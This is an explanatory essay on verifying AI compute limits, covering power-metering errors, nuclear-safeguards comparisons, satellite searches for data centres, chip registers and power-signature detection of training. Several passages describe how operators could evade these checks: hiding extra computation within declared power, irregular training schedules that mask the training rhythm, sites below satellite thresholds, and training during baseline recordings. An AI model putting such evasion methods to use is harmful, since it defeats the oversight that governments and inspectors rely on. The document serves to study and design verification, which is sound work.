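National metrology institutes measure power far more accurately than any utility. *Quantum sampling AC standard for electrical power metrology* (Trinchera, Durandetto and Serazio, 2024) reports a relative uncertainty below 8 parts per million for their conventional standards. *Power and Energy Measurements at NIST* (Nelson) gives about 15 parts per million for the American equivalent.

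Some institutes now use quantum effects to measure power. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. When microwaves of frequency f shine on n junctions in a row, the voltage across them can take the value

**voltage = n × f × h / 2q,**

where h is Planck's constant and q is the charge of an electron. Both constants have exact values, and an atomic clock fixes the frequency to about one part in ten billion. Trinchera and colleagues used 8,192 junctions to produce up to 1.2 volts. They fed this known voltage and the signals they wanted to measure into the same digitiser by turns, so that they could correct the digitiser's errors as they went. Their results agreed with Italy's national power standard to within 15 parts per million. Waltrip, Gong and colleagues, in *AC Power Standard Using a Programmable Josephson Voltage Standard*, describe a similar system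 at NIST. A European project, EURAMET's *Quantum traceability for AC power standards*, built one that less experienced institutes could copy.

So far the quantum standards have mainly made calibration faster and more direct. Their known voltage is only about a volt, so the institutes still need conventional sensors to scale down 240 volts and 5 amperes, and those sensors have their own errors. A power station's current is thousands of times larger than 5 amperes.

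Measurements also lose accuracy between NIST and the utility. When NIST compares its measurements with those of a customer's calibration laboratory, the uncertainty is typically 0.03 to 0.05 percent at about 95 percent confidence, or 150 to 250 parts per million as a standard deviation. The uncertainty arises because both laboratories' equipment drifts, and so does the instrument carried between them.

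A better national standard would improve an energy balance only slightly. If every meter had the same error of 10 parts per million, the error would mostly cancel between supply and use, so it would change the residual in the 3.6 TW example by only 3 MW.

### A race between precision and growth

Suppose utilities could nevertheless reduce the whole shared error of the balance from 0.2 percent to 10 parts per million. That is an improvement by a factor of 200, so it would offset growth until throughput was 200 times larger. The number of years this takes is

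**years = ln(200) / ln(1 + yearly growth).**

With an error of 0.2 percent, the limit for world electricity is 24 GW. The last column of the table shows how long the improvement would last if the inspector first used part of it to lower the limit to 1 GW.

| Yearly growth | Years with the limit held at 24 GW | Years with the limit held at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 179 | 72 |
| 10% | 56 | 22 |
| 20% | 29 | 12 |

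World electricity use is growing at about 3 percent a year, and data-centre use at 17 percent.

These figures are only an illustration. They assume every shared error falls to 10 parts per million, including errors that have nothing to do with meters. Utilities would also have to improve the entire system in step with growth, and the meters would have to stay accurate for years in hot cabinets and damp cellars. After that, further progress would require better national standards, because a laboratory can't adjust a meter more accurately than it knows its own reference.

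### A century of electricity meters

A century ago, most electricity meters used a spinning disc, and a good one was accurate to about 2 percent. By the early 1990s, the international standard for electronic meters included class 0.2, which allows an error of about 0.2 percent, and the 2020 edition added class 0.1. The error limit of the best class thus fell about 20-fold in a century, or 3 percent a year. Over the same period, world electricity generation grew more than a hundredfold, from something like 200 TWh a year in the mid-1920s to 31,779 TWh in 2025. If shared error had also fallen 20-fold, the detection limit would still have risen at least fivefold.

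Meters have kept pace better since the early 1990s. The error allowed in the best accuracy class has halved while world electricity generation has grown about 2.6-fold, so on the same assumption the detection limit would have risen by only about 30 percent. If the best meters improved at 3 percent a year, their average rate over the century, they could match the present growth of electricity use.

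Household meters have improved by a factor of two at most, and many are still class 2. Much of the improvement in the most accurate meters came from replacing discs with electronics, which utilities can do only once. Accuracy classes also limit each meter's error without specifying how much of that error is shared across meters. A thousand class 2 meters with independent errors can give a more accurate total than a thousand class 0.2 meters that all read 0.1 percent high.

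### Target values for nuclear measurements

Nuclear inspectors have recorded more explicitly how accurate they expect measurements to be. In 1979 a working group of ESARDA, a European association for research on nuclear safeguards, listed target uncertainties for laboratory analysis. The 1988 edition added sampling errors. The IAEA published its own list in 1993, which also covered weights and volumes, and revised it in 2000 and 2010. The latest edition, *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), gives the accuracy that a typical plant should achieve under normal conditions.

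The 1979 list covered only laboratory analysis, so an older survey is a better starting point for comparing the whole measurement. *Problems in Accountability Measurements Associated with the Interim Chemical Processing Program* (Arnold and Gresky, 1959) collects figures from pilot plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It gives limits that should hold 95 percent of the time, so the standard deviations in the table are half those limits. The combined IAEA figures include a small error in density.

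| Error in measuring incoming plutonium | Oak Ridge, 1959 | IAEA target, older plant | IAEA target, new large plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of solution | 0.33% | 0.36% | 0.12% |
| Laboratory analysis | 1.25% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Sampling | not listed | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Combined | 1.3% | 0.59% | 0.48% |

Laboratory analysis improved more than fourfold, but volume measurements improved only in plants with specially designed tanks. Excluding sampling error, which the Oak Ridge survey did not list, the combined error at a new plant is about a quarter of the 1959 figure. But annual plutonium throughput grew from about 300 kg at Karlsruhe to a planned 6,600 kg at Rokkasho, a factor of 22. Even if all the improvement had come after Karlsruhe opened in 1971, the detection limit would have risen more than fivefold.

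The IAEA also has figures for the expected error of a plant's whole balance, the quantity that matters most to an inspector. They include the 1 percent that Miller used for Rokkasho. The IAEA set these figures in the 1970s and has never revised them, although it acknowledges that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago. Some plants may now have smaller errors.

### Errors that better meters leave in place

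More accurate electricity meters don't correct a faulty loss calculation or a wrong estimate of what street lamps use. They also don't correct errors in the energy content of fuel, which affect a balance of all energy. A power station's operators can weigh its coal precisely and still not know how much energy it contains, because one more percentage point of water lowers the energy in a tonne by slightly more than 1 percent. Coal supplies about 5 TW worldwide. If everyone overestimated its energy content by 1 percent, the balance would be wrong by 50 GW, nearly as much as all data centres draw.

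Laboratories can burn samples of coal to measure their energy, but a sample from the surface of a heap may be drier than the rest. Gas meters record volume, which rises by about 1 percent for every 3°C of warming at constant pressure, and the energy in a cubic metre depends on the mixture of gases. Inconsistent definitions can cause even larger errors. The energy content of natural gas is about 10 percent higher if it includes the heat released when water vapour in the exhaust condenses. If suppliers count that heat and users don't, the difference will look like a large diversion.

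### The Twente tests

A meter can also have a fault that its accuracy class doesn't reveal. Frank Leferink and Cees Keyer of the University of Twente, together with Anton Melentjev, tested nine electronic meters made between 2004 and 2014. Over six months, they connected the meters to heaters, energy-saving lamps, LED lamps and dimmers, and compared the readings with the energy used. Five read far too high, by up to 582 percent, and two read about 30 percent too low. The largest errors occurred when dimmers controlled energy-saving and LED lamps. The university estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had meters of types that could be inaccurate.

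MeterEMI (2020), a European research project that followed up the tests, traced the most startling errors to meters that measure current with a Rogowski coil. This sensor responds to how quickly the current changes, so the meter's electronics have to add up its output to recover the current. A dimmer switches the current on abruptly, which can produce a spike in the coil's output too large for the electronics to handle, making the sum wrong. All the faulty meters had passed the approval tests required by European law, because those tests used smooth currents that never produced such spikes.

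The industry objected that the tests were unrealistic. According to BEAMA's *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017), ESMIG, the European association of smart-meter companies, argued that the interference "grossly" exceeded EU limits and would not occur in any normal household. ZVEI's *Messgenauigkeit Smart Meter*, a statement by the German electrical industry, calls the tests flawed and unrealistic.

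The Dutch grid operators gave a more detailed reply in Netbeheer Nederland's *Slimme energiemeters in huis correct en nauwkeurig* (2023). They had repeated the experiment with the university and the Dutch metrology institute and obtained the same errors. They then asked energy suppliers throughout 2016 to pass on complaints about unexplained consumption. They received a few dozen cases from more than eight million households. In nearly all of them, the meter was correct and the operators found another cause, such as a pond pump, a broken sauna or a new baby. One case was still under investigation.

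This is good evidence that errors of several hundred percent are rare in homes, but much weaker evidence against errors of a few percent, because few customers would notice them and customers whose meters read low have no reason to complain. An energy balance is sensitive to these smaller errors. If the 750,000 households used 300 watts each on average and their meters read 10 percent high, the accounts would show 22 MW of use that did not exist, and a diverter could take that much without leaving a residual.

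Later work found at least one serious error outside the laboratory. University of Twente's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes a Dutch house whose meter recorded electricity being generated, although the house had no solar panels or other generator. The error appeared after someone installed a remote-controlled switch behind a television. In *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors to changes in non-sinusoidal load*, researchers gradually adjusted a dimmer and its load, and in the most extreme case the readings ranged from five times the true consumption to almost nothing. They acknowledge that such combinations may not be typical in homes. But if small changes in the load affect the error this much, an inspector cannot correct for it with a fixed percentage.

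Testing can reduce the problem. The MeterEMI project recorded the currents of real appliances and buildings so that laboratories could replay them to meters, and NMi, a Dutch testing company, now offers tests with this kind of interference. The project aimed for an uncertainty of 0.1 percent, about a hundred times that of the best measurements of smooth currents. Measurements of the currents that modern electronics draw are therefore much further from reaching 10 parts per million than measurements of smooth currents are.

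### Where to spend money

Because independent errors combine by their squares, the largest one disproportionately affects the total. The next table shows this for the 3.6 TW example, using assumed errors that are each shared across the system but independent of one another.

| Source of error | Assumed error | Effect on the residual | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply meters | 0.1% of 3,600 GW | 3.6 GW | 18% |
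| Customers' meters | 0.1% of 3,300 GW | 3.3 GW | 15% |
| Calculated losses | 2% of 300 GW | 6.0 GW | 49% |
| Unmetered uses | 10% of 36 GW | 3.6 GW | 18% |
| All together | | 8.5 GW | 100% |

The detection limit is 28 GW. If utilities cut every meter's error a hundredfold, to 10 parts per million, the limit would fall to 23 GW. Halving only the error in the calculated losses would lower it to 22 GW.

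The nuclear targets have the same pattern. The special tanks in new plants cut the systematic error in volume from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. But the combined systematic error of the input measurement only falls from 0.35 to 0.30 percent, because sampling and laboratory analysis still contribute 0.2 percent each. Even a small flow can matter if operators measure it badly enough. At Oak Ridge, waste held less than 1 percent of the plutonium, but operators measured it with an error of 15 percent. That error made up about a fifth of the error that Arnold and Gresky calculated for products and waste together.

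An inspector with a limited budget should therefore start by improving the estimate of losses. Meters that record the current every few minutes would help even if they were no more accurate than the old ones, because a monthly total does not show the peaks in current that cause the heaviest losses. Temperature sensors on a sample of lines would show whether the loss calculation assumes the right resistance.

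Unmetered uses are also cheap to check. If the true consumption of similar installations typically differs from the estimate by 20 percent, temporary meters on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, would reduce the uncertainty of the average to about 0.6 percent, and the error in the 36 GW from 3.6 to about 0.2 GW. MeterEMI gives an average cost of €220 for installing a smart meter. At that rate, the 1,000 meters would cost €220,000, while replacing the 200 million smart meters planned for Europe would cost €44 billion.

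Halving the error in losses and sampling the unmetered uses would together lower the detection limit from 28 to 19 GW without replacing any meters with more accurate ones. If electricity use grew by 3 percent a year and the relative errors stayed the same, the limit would return to 28 GW in about 13 years.

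## Checks that do not rely on the total balance

Even after the cheapest improvements, the detection limit for the 3.6 TW system was 19 GW, and it would keep rising with electricity use. But an inspector can also look for the building that houses the computers, count the chips, or meter a single data centre. These checks need not become less sensitive as energy use grows, because a 10 MW data centre gives off the same heat whether the rest of the world uses 3.6 TW or 10,000 TW.

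### Searching for buildings

The equipment that removes a data centre's heat is usually visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. A grid balance misses a site that runs on its own generator, but the site still needs cooling, so a satellite can reveal it.

The detection threshold depends mainly on the type of cooling. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW AI data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out. At 1 MW, the site would use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, it would fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning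 units.

The direct evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. But they also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

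With current chips, a site just below the 10 MW threshold can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4's training took. A diverter with 36 sites of 9 MW could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, if training works well across that many sites. The threshold does not rise with world energy use, but the amount of computation possible below it grows as chips become more efficient.

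### What existing searches cover

Epoch AI has the most detailed public catalogue of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. They distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Building permits often supply the address and the planned capacity.

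The researchers also use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

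The satellite threshold has exceptions, even among sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips, which could easily draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

The catalogue began in 2025 with 13 sites in the United States and now covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment. Part of that growth comes from wider coverage, not new construction. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue includes 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 2026 (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent). Koopmanschap and Barten cite an older figure of 15 percent.

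If the catalogue covers the same share of power as of computing capacity, sites outside it have about 18 GW of equipment, with a range of 4 to 37 GW. Most of these sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mainly in the United States, and acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could together be significant. Others have their own lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research company SemiAnalysis sells a model that also relies on satellite images. But to rule out hidden sites, an inspector would have to account for all the remaining capacity, which would grow with the industry if coverage stayed at 46 percent.

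### More buildings and more false leads

The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the inspector looks for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably omits many in China and many that companies run for themselves. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW.

A data centre can look like other buildings in a utility's records, because aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cold stores also draw steady power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines can look similar too, and US officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. A 100 kW data centre has a load like that of many ordinary commercial customers.

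Suppose 100,000 buildings have enough cooling equipment to be worth checking, and a search of satellite images wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The inspector then has 1,000 false leads. If economic growth raises the number of such buildings tenfold, the inspector will have 10,000 false leads unless the search becomes more accurate.

A separate source of evidence can greatly reduce that number. If utility records also wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary buildings, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, both checks will flag only about ten of the 100,000. However, an inspector who follows up only the buildings flagged by both checks will miss more hidden sites. If each check independently catches 90 percent of these sites, both will flag only 81 percent.

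The inspector can settle the remaining leads one at a time, ideally with a visit. How much a visit reveals about one building does not depend on how many other buildings there are. More inspectors can therefore handle more leads, whereas more people reading the same faulty meters would not reduce a shared error in an energy balance.

### Why counting can be exact

Power can take any value, so every meter reading has some error, but chips come in whole numbers. If an inspector counts 10,000 chips in a building and a colleague finds 9,999, one of them has made a mistake, and they can compare serial numbers to find it instead of accepting the difference as normal uncertainty. Nuclear inspectors have the same advantage at most power reactors, where they can count sealed, numbered fuel assemblies instead of measuring a flow of dissolved plutonium.

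A complete register of every chip's serial number, owner and location could in principle reveal a single missing chip, no matter how many others there were. An inspector would still have to check that the objects in the racks were the registered chips, and the parties would have to agree on which chips to register. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

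The existing records are far from complete. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced, or 78 percent, to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even for a traced chip, the records may show which company owns it but not which building it is in.

### When the register has gaps

If a fixed percentage of chips is always unaccounted for, the number that could be diverted grows with the total, which is the same problem that a fixed relative error causes. One percent of the 20.2 million chips is 202,000. If these were all H100s, they would draw about 370 MW including cooling, and in 100 days they could do more computation than it took to train Grok 4. If the total number of chips doubled and 1 percent were still missing, a diverter could have 404,000.

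But nothing forces the gap to stay at a fixed percentage. Let M be the number of chips missing when the register starts, and let q be the share of later production that escapes registration. If nobody finds or discards any of the missing chips, then

**missing chips = M + q × chips produced since the start.**

If no new chips escape (q is zero), the number does not rise above M as the industry grows, and it falls as old chips fail. If M is one million and 0.1 percent of the next 100 million chips escape, the number rises to 1.1 million, not counting failures.

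Keeping q close to zero is more realistic for chips than for most goods, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processor chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect inspectors to be able to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories that make these chips.

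If tracking new chips works, the inspector has to search for hidden sites only once, to find the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall.

Inspectors may also be unable to check every registered chip. Suppose they examine a random sample of n chips, and a share f of the registered chips is missing. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is approximately

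**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.**

To have a 95 percent chance of discovering that 1,000 chips are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 300 chips if the total is 100,000, and about 30,000 if it is 10 million. If the sample size stays fixed, the number of chips that can go missing unnoticed therefore grows with the total. The inspector can prevent this by examining the same percentage of chips whatever the total, which takes more work as the total grows but doesn't require more accurate checks.

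### Hidden computation at declared data centres

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. The operator of a declared data centre might run extra computation alongside the work it reports. An energy balance would not reveal this, because all the site's power counts as declared use.

Comparing the power reading with the reported computation may help, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values multiplied and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden computation is consistent with a power reading. They express this amount as β, a fraction of the computation that the machine could do in the same time using the declared number format.

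An operator who wants to hide work faces two limits. The total energy must still be low enough for the declared work to explain it, and the hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller limit applies:

**β = the smaller of h × (r₁ − r₂)/r₃ + b and (1 − h) × g.**

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work could need as much as r₁ or as little as r₂ joules per operation, and the most energy-efficient hidden operation needs r₃ joules. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and g is how many times faster the hidden operations can run than the declared ones.

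Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. Declared work with 16-bit numbers used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden work with 8-bit whole numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and run twice as fast. The term b was about 0.26. The worst case for the inspector is when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16, because the chip is free 58 percent of the time and the hidden operations run at double speed. The power reading therefore can't exclude hidden work equivalent to 116 percent of what the whole machine could do in the declared format.

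The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because the calculation assumes that declared work, hidden work and idle power can all take the values most favourable to the operator at once. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity without raising its total energy above that of an honest run. Their measurements therefore put the true worst case for this chip between 0.41 and 1.16.

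Further information lowers the bound. Each row of the next table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Bound on hidden computation |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work is as costly as two tested parts of an AI model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

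The lower rows need strong assumptions. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed; otherwise the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for finding the clock speed is ready for use. They also assume that the inspector's chips need almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. If the two used different makes of chip, the bound in the second row might be 0.54. The large drop to 0.071 comes from limiting what the hidden work can be. The operations that used the least energy of those the researchers measured multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing, while the parts of a real AI model needed about five times as much energy per operation.

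Even the full calculation assumes that the meter is trusted and perfect, and that the declared work really took place. Kimpson and colleagues read the power from the chip's own sensor, but an inspector would need an external meter, which would also record the power used for cooling and lost in the power supply. They could not vary the clock speed, and they do not give a version of the formula for a whole data centre.

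If the fractions nevertheless held for the 15.7 GW of equipment in Epoch AI's catalogue, a bound of 0.059 would allow as much hidden computation as 0.9 GW of that equipment could do, and the demonstrated 0.41 would allow as much as 6.4 GW could do. Better meters would not reduce these amounts, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Adding up many chips would not help either, because the operator could exploit the same uncertainty on all of them. The amount of computation that could be hidden would grow in proportion to declared computing capacity, which has recently grown much faster than energy use.

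### The rhythm of training

A meter that takes readings quickly enough can also show what kind of work a data centre is doing. During ordinary training, all the chips draw less power at the same time whenever they exchange results, about once a second. During inference, when the chips answer users' requests, power use varies much less regularly.

The rhythm is hard to recognise because it drifts. Each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated processor or a congested connection changes the pace of the whole run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that astronomers use to search for faint gravitational waves whose frequency drifts.

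Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median for that frame. The program then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

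**score = (sum of contrasts − total steps between frequencies) / number of frames.**

The program scores a path through the frequencies over time, subtracting one point each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency. A slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score because the path can follow it, while random fluctuations would make the path jump around. The program raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold that inference exceeds 1 percent of the time.

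In simulations where operators made no attempt to hide their training runs, the test detected every run with moderate drift and 96 percent with the most extreme drift tested, its lowest rate. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs without drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so the five-minute records that Australian utilities use for billing would be useless for this purpose.

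Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most failed or slowed the training considerably. The most effective one, an irregular training schedule, hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a test that combined all the periods in a day still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In experiments with a very small language model, the irregular schedules also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same performance. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

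All the power readings came from a computer model. Its description of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Their method also detects any regular load, not only training. Some inference runs in regular batches, and one chip's own power control produced a rhythm in the same range. The method would miss training if the chips don't work in step or if their rhythm falls outside the frequencies searched. Energy storage inside the data centre could also smooth out the fluctuations, and the inspector would then need another meter closer to the chips.

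The sensitivity depends on the load behind one meter, not on world energy use. In the simulations, the program detected runs that made up as little as 20 percent of the data centre's computing load. If that were the smallest detectable share at every site, the smallest detectable run would draw 2 MW at a 10 MW site and 200 MW at a 1 GW site. The share might be lower at larger sites, because the power draw of chips that train together fluctuates in step, while the fluctuations of independent jobs partly cancel out. The smallest detectable run would then grow only with the square root of the load, by the same arithmetic as for independent meter errors. An inspector could avoid even that growth by adding meters as the load grows, so that the load behind each one stays the same.

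More meters would cause more false alarms. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in every five-minute period, it would have about three a day, and 99 sites would have nearly 300 a day in total. The test that combines many periods would reduce false alarms to about one site in a thousand, provided the errors in different periods are independent.

### Comparing each chip with a recording

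An inspector can record what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything different, instead of looking for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200, a successor to the H100. He clamped a probe to its power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference.

A program that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods with prohibited training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 short episodes of training interspersed with inference, typically within three seconds.

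The method depends on a complete and honest recording, much as a sequential test depends on a baseline free of diversion. If the inspector forgets to record a permitted kind of work, the program usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. An inspector can test the program with known training, but this does not reveal every corrupted recording.

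This one chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 110,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but even a rate 100 times lower would produce more than 1,000 an hour. An inspector with probes on every chip would have to combine the probes' evidence or wait for repeated alarms before investigating.

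### How each check scales

The next table compares how the checks would change as energy use and computing grow.

| Check | Smallest thing it can find | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy balance with a shared error | A fixed percentage of throughput | The power that can go missing |
| Satellite search | A site of about 10 MW | The number of buildings and false leads |
| Tracking chips from the factory | One chip, in principle | The number of chips, but not necessarily the number of factories |
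| Chip register with a fixed percentage gap | More chips than the gap normally contains | The number of chips that can go missing |
| Total energy at declared data centres | A fraction of declared capacity | The computation that can be hidden |
| Training rhythm, with the same load behind each meter | A large enough part of that load | The number of meters and false alarms |
| Current probe on each chip | Training on one chip | The number of probes and false alarms |

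A larger economy can employ more inspectors, so it may be able to search a growing number of sites. Suppose each data centre above 10 MW requires 20 working days of inspection a year. About 120 inspectors could cover the upper estimate of 1,325 sites. If energy use grew 500-fold, to 10,000 TW, and the number of sites grew with it, the task would require about 60,000 inspectors. They would be the same small share of the workforce if it had also grown 500-fold. If the workforce grew more slowly than energy use, the inspectors would need more automation.

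Such a search can still miss more power if more people try to hide sites. Suppose an inspector misses 1 percent of hidden sites, each drawing 10 MW. With ten hidden sites, there is about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one. With 5,000, the inspector would miss about 50, which would draw 500 MW in total. Unlike the detection limit of an energy balance with a shared error, the missed power would not grow with total energy use if the number of diverters stayed the same.
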